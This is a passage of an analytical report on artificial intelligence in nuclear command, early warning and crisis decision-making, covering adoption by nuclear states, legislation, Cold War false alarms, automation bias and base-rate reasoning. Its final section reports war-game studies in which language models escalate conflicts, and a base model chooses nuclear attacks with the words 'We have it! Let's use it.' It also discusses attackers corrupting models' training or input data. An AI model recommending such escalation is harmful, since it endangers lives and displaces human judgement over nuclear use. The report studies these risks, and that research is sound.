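Situation monitoring has been automated the longest. According to the workshop's participants, the United States uses rule-based programs to combine data from several command centres for early warning. They considered this low-risk but were more worried about the possibility of using generative AI for the same job, because it could invent data and mislead the people reading it.

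AI is further developed in intelligence and reconnaissance, but mostly outside the nuclear system. The air force announced in 2023 that it planned to fit B-52s with modular pods whose sensors use AI. The B-52 carries both conventional and nuclear weapons, so the pods could help crews find targets in a conventional war without necessarily being part of any nuclear mission.

Network defence is the one area inside nuclear command where independent analysts report continuing progress with AI. Scharre and Depp (2026) single it out in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, an interview that revisits their 2024 article. They do not describe the software, and its effect would depend on what it is allowed to do. A program that only flags suspicious traffic for an operator does not change the network, but one that blocks traffic by itself could mistakenly cut a link that carries warnings or orders during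 a crisis.

### Planning, decisions and orders

The Pentagon uses AI to plan conventional operations, but there is no well-documented case of AI being used to draw up American nuclear war plans. In December 2024 the department announced four trials of generative AI covering fifteen kinds of work, including command and control and decision support. Saalman's survey includes the trials as background because the department did not present them as nuclear projects.

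The workshop's participants put planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses. A planning model needs extensive data on the enemy's forces, geography and likely threats, which they wanted to come from observation rather than theory. They were particularly uneasy about software that predicts an adversary's behaviour or estimates what the adversary believes about American forces. A president would want help most with these judgements, but nobody can check them before acting.

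The use of AI in the decision itself is still only a subject of discussion. The same is largely true of its use in force direction, the passing and carrying out of orders. Saalman reports that the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center sees potential for AI in radio receivers, bomber crews' terminals and the voice conferences that connect a president with advisers. The workshop's participants suggested that AI could help verify identities and signals. Neither source documents a working system.

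The missiles also do not appear to use AI. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in connection with the Trident submarine-launched missile. The land-based Minuteman III has a sophisticated guidance system, but it was not designed to learn or adapt.

### Modernising American nuclear command

Old equipment partly explains this slow adoption. Until 2019 one of the systems that sends orders to American launch crews still used eight-inch floppy disks. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes a network that engineers designed during the Cold War, often with analogue technology, and are only now converting to digital. Digital equipment is faster and easier to connect, but it gives hackers more ways in.

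The workshop's participants thought this work was still at an early stage and that much of the system was too outdated to run AI in operations. They saw the delay as an opportunity, because it is easier to decide which parts of a new system should never contain a learned model while engineers are still writing its requirements than after the equipment is in service.

No single organisation controls the work, which involves more than 200 programmes. The head of Strategic Command nominally leads the enterprise, but Hays finds that too many responsibilities are divided among other bodies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Nominee Wants More B-21s* quotes Admiral Richard Correll, then the nominee to lead Strategic Command, as saying that one air force command was the point of contact for 68 percent of the nuclear command and control systems. A divided programme may adopt AI slowly. It may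 also adopt AI piecemeal, so that no single office knows everywhere it is used.

Strategic Command's statements describe plans for AI more than existing uses. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told the Senate that it "will use" AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays reasonably takes this as a sign of growing momentum. But Cotton also said that the command needed data scientists, and that there were opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". His reference to a gap strongly suggests that the command's nuclear systems did not yet depend on machine learning.

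Correll, his successor, has been less specific. Salem, in *STRATCOM*, reports a speech in which Correll listed integrating AI and autonomous systems alongside modernising nuclear command and fielding new conventional weapons. That doesn't establish that the AI is going into nuclear command. His written answers in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* list six responsibilities assigned to Strategic Command, including global strike and operations in the electromagnetic spectrum. The command could use AI heavily in those two without changing how a president receives a warning.

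### Other nuclear states

Saalman's survey covers China, India and the United States, and she ranks China a distant second to the United States in official disclosure. It is the best public inventory, but she looked for the systems with the strongest potential for AI, so a weapon's inclusion does not show that it contains any. She also defines nuclear systems broadly. She counts the American F-22 fighter as technically nuclear-capable, although it has no nuclear role, and includes India's Akash, an air-defence missile not usually listed among India's nuclear forces.

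China's official evidence is thin. In a November 2025 white paper the government said it was building up strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response, but the passage Saalman quotes does not mention AI. Procurement records and press reports contain more detail:

- **Cyber defence:** the military branch then responsible for space and cyber operations reportedly ordered an AI platform for detecting cyber threats in November 2020.
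- **Sensors:** Chinese engineers put AI on the Jilin-1 commercial imaging satellite in 2022 and reportedly reached 95 percent precision in identifying small objects.
- **Missile warning:** researchers at the air force's early-warning academy have reportedly worked on predicting the course of hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre on their way to a target.
- **Language models:** the army reportedly uses DeepSeek's model for non-combat support, and military researchers have connected an experimental system to commercial chatbots.

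The contracts are fairly good evidence that the Chinese military was buying AI, but not that its nuclear forces were using it. Saalman mostly infers the role of AI in particular nuclear weapons. She writes that AI "would" improve the accuracy of the DF-26 missile and that two bombers "may" have some AI. The discussions of AI that she reviewed do not mention China's submarine-launched missiles.

The clearest Indian example is in manufacturing. The director of a government missile laboratory said in February 2025 that it was using AI to streamline production, including that of the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles. Saalman also writes that India's Rafale fighters have a French AI processor that handles airborne images up to a hundred times faster than earlier equipment. But India's jets may not have it, because their deliveries ended in 2022 and the trade report she cites on the upgraded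 camera pod dates from November 2024. She reports that the navy is thought to be adding AI to the systems that monitor propulsion, power and damage on its next warships, including nuclear vessels.

Evidence on the remaining states is weaker still. The Rafale carries France's air-launched nuclear missile, so the same pod is a plausible example of AI on a French nuclear aircraft, though the pod processes images. Britain's nuclear force is made up entirely of submarines armed with the American Trident missile, so Saalman's finding about Trident applies there too, but it provides no evidence about British planning or communications.

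Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead over very long distances. It would have to navigate without a crew, possibly for days, but it could do this without machine learning, and navigating on its own does not mean it would decide whether to attack. There is no comparable well-documented example for Pakistan, official or inferred. Secrecy is a poor reason to assume either that a state has AI in its forces or that it doesn't.

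### The case that little has changed

Someone who thinks the fears are overstated can build a good argument from this record.

1. Nuclear command has used computers since the 1950s, and leaders have kept the authority to decide. More software is a continuation of that history.
2. Nuclear organisations are cautious. Participants with government experience told the Federation's workshop that people are unwilling to take risks with nuclear command, and that most would expect AI to do more harm than good there.
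3. Much of the equipment cannot run modern AI, and new defence companies have little to sell that could replace it. Without clear funding from Congress, that will not change soon.
4. The Pentagon has other priorities. Scharre and Depp said in June 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work.

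The fourth point is the best evidence. Scharre and Depp are outside analysts, but they take the risks of nuclear AI seriously and have no obvious reason to play down its adoption. Their assessment is also consistent with Cotton's remark about a gap.

The others have limits. Past automation mostly followed fixed rules, so its long history is a weak guide to how learned models will behave. Workshop participants disagreed about how cautious leaders would be. Some expected older leaders to distrust AI, while others replied that leaders often accept it more readily than the people below them. The United States is paying to replace the old equipment, so that obstacle will shrink as the programme advances.

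These points make it unlikely that AI used within nuclear command has already transformed it. But Scharre and Depp's list of priorities includes intelligence analysis, which nuclear commanders depend on, and planning, which they draw on.

### Entry through the systems that feed nuclear decisions

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams warns that AI is already entering nuclear forces through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, and that governments lack the safeguards to manage it. She argues that the usual debate about keeping a human in charge misses much of the danger, because a leader can hold full authority and still rely on a model's assessments.

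This is close to Shanahan's worry about image-sorting models. In a hypothetical crisis, a model examines satellite images and labels forty vehicles leaving a base as missile launchers. An analyst checks ten of the labels, finds that they look right and reports that the enemy is probably dispersing its nuclear missiles. A second agency repeats the judgement, and an adviser tells the president that two agencies agree. If the model mistook thirty fuel trucks for launchers, nobody in the room would know that a model was involved or that both reports depended on it.

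The argument depends on conventional intelligence staffs using AI, which they do, most visibly in recent wars. It also depends on their work reaching nuclear commanders. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* describes Strategic Command as relying on data that the Defense Intelligence Agency collects. Hays says that the new nuclear command network has to fit with a wider Pentagon project to link the sensors and forces of all the services. In China, according to research that Saalman cites, warning data probably go to joint theatre command posts, which also serve conventional forces.

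There is less support for the later steps, in which nuclear staffs cannot see or check the model's contribution and its output changes what a leader believes. The workshop's participants feared that users would apply models built for conventional forces to purposes their designers never intended. That is plausible, especially where the same forces have both conventional and nuclear roles. But there is no public example of a model's error reaching a nuclear decision, and Williams's evidence that AI matters in such systems comes largely from conventional conflicts.

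Intelligence has always passed through many people before reaching leaders, and analysts made serious mistakes long before they had AI. A mislabelled photograph also should not be enough to produce a missile warning, which depends on infrared sensors and radar. These points are reassuring about the half-hour after a launch, but less so about a crisis lasting days, when leaders are judging an enemy's intentions, which radar cannot detect.

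So the "back seat" assessment and Williams's warning can both be right, since the first describes where the Pentagon is focusing its effort and the second concerns where the results may end up. But Williams goes too far when she calls AI's role in nuclear operations an emerging reality, because she doesn't identify any nuclear operation in which AI has played a role.

### Rules and reviews

American law does contain some safeguards, despite Williams's complaint that they are missing. In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the principle that carrying them out requires positive human actions. But this is a statement of policy, with no procedure for judging a proposed system. Participants in the Federation's workshop, held about two months after the act became law, knew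 of no official American guidance or metrics for judging such a system or for comparing AI with a simpler remedy.

Congress did little to fill the gap in the next year's act, which became law in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) places the main AI provisions under the act's title on cyberspace. The Institute for Law & AI highlights a steering committee on the future of AI and a framework for assessing models, both for the Defense Department as a whole. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reviews the act's notable nuclear provisions, which concentrate on missiles, bombers and late deliveries, and mentions none about AI.

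According to Small Wars Journal, President Trump directed the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to revise its directive on autonomous weapons within ninety days. Five days later, however, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence act that would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the committee did not adopt the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

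The committee therefore chose to prohibit a use of AI that no one has documented, but not one that could influence the options a president sees. Its draft would also create a register of failures and near misses in military AI, which could help with the systems that inform nuclear decisions. But the Pentagon office that would check whether autonomous weapons and military AI work as expected faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill in early December, so none of this was law.

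Williams proposes fail-safe reviews, which are periodic, independent searches for ways nuclear weapons could be used by accident or without authority. Past reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She doubts that either assumption is safe with AI. If AI affects nuclear decisions mainly through conventional intelligence, reviewers would also need access to software that its owners do not regard as nuclear, including commercial models that companies update on their own schedule. A review limited to nuclear command systems could find no faults in them and still overlook the model that labelled the trucks.

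## Early warning: false alarms, missed attacks and time to decide

American missile warning still relies heavily on fixed rules, so the dispute about AI in early warning is mostly about what learned models would add. A warning system can report a false attack or miss a real one, and more sensitive sensors miss fewer attacks but produce more false alarms. After investigating a run of false alarms, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

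### Hopes and fears

Optimists think AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that would separate missiles from false tracks by their speed, shape and altitude, compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier ones, and flag readings that suggest a broken sensor. The defence company Northrop Grumman was working on the problem of false tracks for the US Space Force in 2024. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data so that software can find connections analysts might miss. Agahi gives no results for either project. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) adds that faster processing could give leaders more time to think.

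Pessimists reply that nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train a model on, and that a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. They also worry that an enemy, or a third country hoping to start a war between two others, might deceive the model, and that operators might trust it too much. Agahi shares some of these worries, and notes that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, a judgment that depends on politics as well as physics.

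Cold War false alarms are the best available test of these claims, because real crews had only minutes to work out what was happening.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

Ambiguous signals were common. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conference calls among duty officers in the eighteen months to June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might be a threat to North America. Only four alarms led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None led to the highest level of conference, which includes the president.

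Early on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, was on the call about the warning and described it that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). Two days later, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, he wrote that the cause was still unknown. A Soviet object falling out of orbit was one possible cause but had come to look less probable, and the radar's software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless concluded that the cause was a falling rocket body.

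A far bigger false alarm occurred on 9 November 1979, when software simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display and the warning went out automatically to other command centres. Screens showed 1,400 incoming missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

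In a memo to President Carter included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained what had stopped the error. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had found nothing, and the infrared satellites had detected no launches. Because the sensors also sent data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, officers there noticed the contradiction within a minute. Brown wrote that they had rejected the warning in under six minutes, whereas the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

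Accounts also differ on how far the forces reacted. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter in a top-secret memo that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. The memo is probably the better source, although Brown had an interest in reassuring the president.

The alarm of 15 March 1980 began when a Soviet submarine force fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Early tracking of one missile produced a range of possible impact points that included the United States.

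The next failure was in a communications device. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the events from declassified records, which disagree on some details. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Officers phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing, but within two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2:37 a Pentagon display showed 200 submarine missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

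Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD judged the information false at 2:40, but at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Strategic Air Command ended its alert at 2:58. Hart and Goldwater describe the conference as a way to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Podvig finds this too generous and sees no good reason why officers did not end the incident much earlier.

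Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD continually sent messages to the other command posts to check the lines, with zeros where the number of missiles would go in a real attack. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its staff could say that there was no attack but could not see why their colleagues thought there was one.

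NORAD then ran the same equipment again to try to reproduce the fault. On 6 June, three days after the earlier false alarm, the fault caused another that was almost identical. Strategic Air Command again sent crews to their bombers and took seventeen minutes to end the alert.

### Petrov's alarm

On 26 September 1983, the computer that processed data from Soviet warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more, according to Sweeney (2022) in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*. The system's designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the signals. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the shift at the Serpukhov-15 bunker, phoned his superiors and told them the alarm was false. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and he had no confirmation from radar. The usual explanation is that the satellites registered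 sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

The popular claim that Petrov alone stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles, repeated in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), is an exaggeration. Russian writers have also questioned it, as in PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020). The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three levels of command would have assessed it before anyone could order a response. Soviet plans also called for retaliating only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, the most drastic likely result would have been a preliminary order preparing the forces to retaliate. That would still have been dangerous in 1983, and Petrov could not know what his superiors would do.

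### Would better software have helped?

Software that is better at recognising missiles could plausibly have helped in October 1979 (a possible falling object), March 1980 (an unclear flight path) and September 1983 (sunlight on clouds). It would not have helped in November 1979 or June 1980, when the sensors were right and the fault was in the computers and links that handled their data.

NORAD dealt with those faults through ordinary engineering. It built a separate site for testing software, changed the format of its line-check messages and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. GAO, which audits for Congress, judged in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that these changes should prevent a repetition, but warned that the sensors could still produce false reports of launches because no system can cover every exception. In 1985 GAO reported that false events had not stopped.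 The optimists can therefore say that a problem remained after these repairs, though better pattern recognition would address only part of it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that AI would have made the false alarm of November 1979 worse. A model combining all the warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the exercise for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains the data that a real attack would produce. Someone had to look beyond the data to realise the warning was false.

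This claim overstates what happened. The exercise data reached NORAD's display, but the satellites and radars detected nothing, and officers at other command posts could see that. A model connected directly to the sensors would have received the same contradictory evidence. Lin would be right about a model that received only NORAD's processed data, or about an exercise realistic enough to simulate every sensor feed. Whether false data would mislead a model depends on where they enter and whether the model has another source.

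Podvig asks readers to imagine the 1980 incident with an AI-generated assessment on the screen instead of a number. A phone call to NORAD might settle nothing if nobody there knew how the software had produced the assessment. The errors of 1980 were also obviously implausible, with missile counts jumping from 2 to 200 to 2,020. A model trained to give a coherent account of an attack might turn corrupted data into something more believable, removing one of the clues the officers relied on.

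### How likely is an alarm to be real?

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a real attack happens once in 100 years. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000.

Over a century, or about 36,525 days, the sensor will produce an average of about 36.5 false alarms and 0.99 real ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is 0.99 divided by 37.5, or about 2.6 percent. The sensor is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that nearly all its alarms are false.

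Engineers could improve on this by making the sensor ten times less prone to false alarms. Or they could add a second sensor, no better than the first, and raise an alarm only if both report an attack on the same day. If the sensors' false alarms are independent, both will give one on only one day in a million.

| Arrangement | False alarms per century | Chance an alarm is real | Chance of missing an attack |
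|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 36.5 | 2.6% | 1% |
| One sensor, a tenth as many false alarms | 3.7 | 21% | 1% |
| Two independent sensors, both required | 0.04 | 96% | 2% |
| Two sensors, half of false alarms coincide | 18 | 5% | 1–2% |

The last row represents what could happen if one model processed the data from both sensors. If the model had a blind spot, and half the time that it misread one sensor's data it misread the other's too, the second sensor would add almost nothing. Even if only one false alarm in a hundred coincided, the chance that a joint alarm was real would drop from 96 to about 73 percent. If one in ten did, the second sensor would help no more than the tenfold improvement to the first.

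The sensors' independence therefore matters more than their accuracy, at least when attacks are this rare. The Pentagon's rule requiring two sources that use different physical principles follows the same logic. Using one model to combine satellite and radar data could undo this protection, even if the model were better than the software it replaced. The drawback of a second sensor is that requiring both to agree raises the chance of missing an attack from 1 to about 2 percent.

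The example assumes a low rate of false alarms. One in 1,000 days is one every 2.7 years, whereas the United States had four threat assessment conferences in about eighteen months. But it also assumes that an attack is equally likely on any day, which nobody would believe in a crisis. If a president already put the chance of an attack that day at one in a hundred, an alarm from the single sensor would be real about 91 percent of the time. In November 1979, officers were sceptical partly because tension with Moscow was low, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. During a confrontation, they would reasonably have found the same false data much harder to dismiss.

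### VRYAN and the supply of evidence

Sources of warning can also lose their independence before any data reach a computer. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. It was called RYAN or VRYAN, after the Russian words for such an attack. Moscow told its officers abroad what to look for, including lights burning late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation of its fears.

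The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American power. A 1990 report by the US president's intelligence advisory board describes a program that used some 40,000 weighted inputs and fixed American strength at 100. A Soviet score below 40 was supposed to mean that the Soviet Union was no longer safe. People who already feared an attack chose what to count and how much each item mattered, so the numbers were less objective than they looked. According to The World, which reported on the document's release in 2015, the board concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" without meaning to.

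VRYAN did not learn from data as a modern model does, and there is no public evidence that its score changed a Soviet decision. Soviet leaders were afraid before they had it. A better program, drawing on sources the KGB had not selected, might have calmed them. But the problem would recur with any model that learned what "preparing to attack" looks like from the files of worried analysts. A hundred reports written to satisfy the same request provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones, and a model that treated them as independent would be overconfident.

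### Training data and deception

Recordings of missile launches are plentiful, though data from a real attack may be missing. In 1980, American satellites were already comparing new signals with the heat signatures of earlier Soviet missiles. A model can learn to recognise a rocket from decades of missile tests and space launches, but not how a large attack would unfold, especially one planned to confuse the defender. The shortage of data is therefore a stronger objection to using a model to judge whether an attack is under way than to using one to recognise missiles.

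An enemy also supplies part of the training data whenever it tests a missile. It could keep an unusual trajectory or a decoy out of its tests and save it for war, and a model trained on those tests might miss it. People would have the same trouble, but they can be suspicious of something that fits no known category, while a model may assign it to one anyway.

Such models are known to give wrong answers with high confidence. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warned in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that attackers could use false data to make neural networks misidentify things with high confidence, and could also corrupt the data used in training. Older software also produced a confident error, at the Oregon radar in 1979, but a deliberate error is worse because an attacker can choose when it happens.

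Someone faking a missile attack from outside the warning system would have to deceive infrared satellites with heat and radars with echoes, at matching times and places, which is much harder than altering a picture on a computer. Corrupting the software that combines the satellite and radar data would be easier, at least for someone who had broken into the network. Using one model for both kinds of data would therefore give attackers a single target, as well as creating a blind spot that affects how both are interpreted.

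An enemy probably has more reason to hide a real attack on a nuclear state than to fake one, since faking one would invite retaliation. Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews who had coped well with the false data of June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. An enemy might produce repeated false alarms until crews stopped taking them seriously. Podvig points out that training officers to expect this trick is also dangerous, because they may then see an attack behind every malfunction.

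A third party would have a better motive for faking an attack. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, considers a state or terrorist group that provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, and Israel's defence ministry then said the story was invented.

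The episode shows that a crude fake can fool a minister, but not that anyone could fool a warning system, and nothing suggests that either country's forces reacted. Johnson accepts that an attack on satellites and radars would probably be beyond less capable groups, but expects AI to make it easier. That may well be right for fake messages and videos, which AI has made easy to produce, but it is still a guess for sensors. In the near term, third parties are more likely to affect what leaders believe before an alarm than to fool sensors, and the example above shows how much that belief matters once the alarm comes.

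### Do operators trust machines too much?

Automation bias has killed people in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Human operators had the final say in both cases. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green cite army investigators who found that Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question". They also cite flight-simulator experiments in which people given a very good but imperfect automated aid missed problems it did not flag, and sometimes followed it when their training indicated that it was wrong.

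*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or wholly obscured aircraft and answer.

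In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct. Participants could keep or change their answer.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. Holding other factors constant, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched in about 20 percent of the rounds with AI advice. The rate was 25 percent among people with some background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they come to know more. Participants also switched more often in harder rounds. They trusted a human more than an AI when both were well tested, but trusted the AI more when both were still in training.

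These rates measure willingness to follow advice, which is not the same as automation bias. The advice was right in half of the conditions that offered it, and changing a wrong answer to a right one is sensible. Participants also had good reason to want help, since during practice they had identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, hardly better than chance. They were members of the public with nothing at stake. The experiment is good evidence that familiarity with AI affects how much people rely on it. It is weaker evidence of how often a trained warning officer would accept a false alarm, and the Patriot cases are more worrying on that point.

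The June 1980 alarms partly support both sides. Officers quickly recognised that the display was wrong, which is what Brown meant by the "human safeguards" he promised Carter. But they had already sent crews to their bombers because of it, while data from the sensors showed no attack. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little when that person is following a checklist that does not include distrusting the machine.

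Better software could make this worse. In the illustrative example, reducing false alarms tenfold means one every 10,000 days, or about 27 years, so an officer might serve a whole career without seeing one. When an alarm came, the odds would still be almost four to one that it was false, but nobody on duty would have any experience of a false alarm, and they might believe it. In 1979 the danger was that crews had seen so many false alarms that they might ignore a real one. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was "complacency" about them.

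Realistic exercises could help with this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing models together with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Higgins suggests using several models trained on different data and letting leaders check the models' conclusions against independent sources. Several models would reduce the risk of a shared blind spot, but only if they also received their data by separate routes. Ten models receiving NORAD's messages in June 1980 would all have received the same false numbers. After that incident, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers, a rule that still makes sense with AI.

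### Who gets the extra minutes?

AI could save only a few minutes in a missile attack on the United States, but that would be a real gain. Blair's timetable gives the warning teams about three minutes for their assessment. If software did it instantly and nothing else changed, the president would have ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven.

But the radar data would not arrive any sooner, so the president would have only satellite evidence during the three extra minutes. That time would still be useful for consulting advisers.

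A missile from a nearby submarine leaves even less time for faster processing to save. Odom told Brzezinski that the October 1979 alarm had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Pakistani missiles could reach Delhi in about the same time. At such short range, faster processing would add seconds, and an enemy could cancel that gain by moving its launchers closer or buying faster missiles.

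Armed forces have also used past improvements in warning for purposes other than giving leaders more time to decide. In the 1950s and 1960s, the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. By 1980, warning was good enough to keep them on the ground and get them airborne in time. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that crews therefore had to raise their alert on any sign of an attack, however unlikely it later proved to be. Keeping armed bombers on the ground was safer day to day, but it made them dependent on the warning system, so a false alarm from a faulty chip could lead crews to start their engines.

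Satellites brought a bigger gain in warning time. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites that followed gave 25 to 30. By the late 1970s, American war plans included an option to launch while an attack was under way. Blair argued that this weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was happening or had already happened. The United States thus used some of the added minutes to make a faster launch possible. But the satellites also helped expose the false alarm of November 1979, so better warning did not only make things worse.

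Higgins fears that states will repeat the pattern by using AI to respond faster, and recommends that governments use it to create time for decisions. Software cannot ensure this, because procedures determine how the saved minutes are used. A government could, for instance, forbid its officers to ask the president for a launch decision before radar has confirmed the satellite data. That would protect against many false alarms, but some missiles launched from a submarine close to the coast might land before the president was asked.

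## Language models as advisers: evidence from simulated nuclear crises

Saving a few minutes matters most when missiles are already in the air. In a crisis that lasts for days, leaders spend far more time than that reading assessments, guessing what the enemy will do and comparing options. A language model could help their staffs with all of this. No language model is publicly known to have advised a leader on nuclear use, so researchers have run simulated crises. In most of them, the models made the decisions themselves.

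### From advice to decision

Suppose two nuclear states have been mobilising for four days. An intelligence staff asks a model to cut 600 reports down to two pages. The model keeps the sightings of missile convoys and drops the only report that enemy soldiers are going home on leave. Another staff asks what the enemy will do if the president waits, and the model forecasts a strike on an airbase. Planners then ask the model for possible responses, get a ranked list of ten, and take the top three to the president. The president has full authority and chooses freely among the three, but nobody discusses the seventh option, a private message to the enemy's leader.

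*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a hypothetical officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. Elbaum and Panter write that American national security staffs have already begun to use versions of commercial models, and they consider wider use inevitable.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, warn that officials could come to follow a model's advice so unthinkingly that the model would in effect be in charge. This would be an extreme case of automation bias. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, flood them with information and speed up escalation.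 According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, states will not let models decide on nuclear war, partly because an enemy could manipulate a model's input data, but AI could still make humans more likely to choose war.

The danger therefore depends on what a model would recommend and how much its recommendation would sway the people reading it. Nearly all the experiments test only what models recommend.

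### The first war games

Rivera and colleagues designed a game in which eight fictional countries dealt with one another for 14 simulated days. One language model played all eight. Each day it chose from 27 actions for each country, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and a separate language model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running each ten times from each of three starting situations.

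All five models escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation later. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never attacked with nuclear weapons, and for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 such attacks made up about 0.2 percent of actions or less. About 7 percent of the actions by GPT-4-Base were nuclear attacks, and it justified one with the words "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Ordinary users do not get such a model, so this result mostly shows how much the later training matters.

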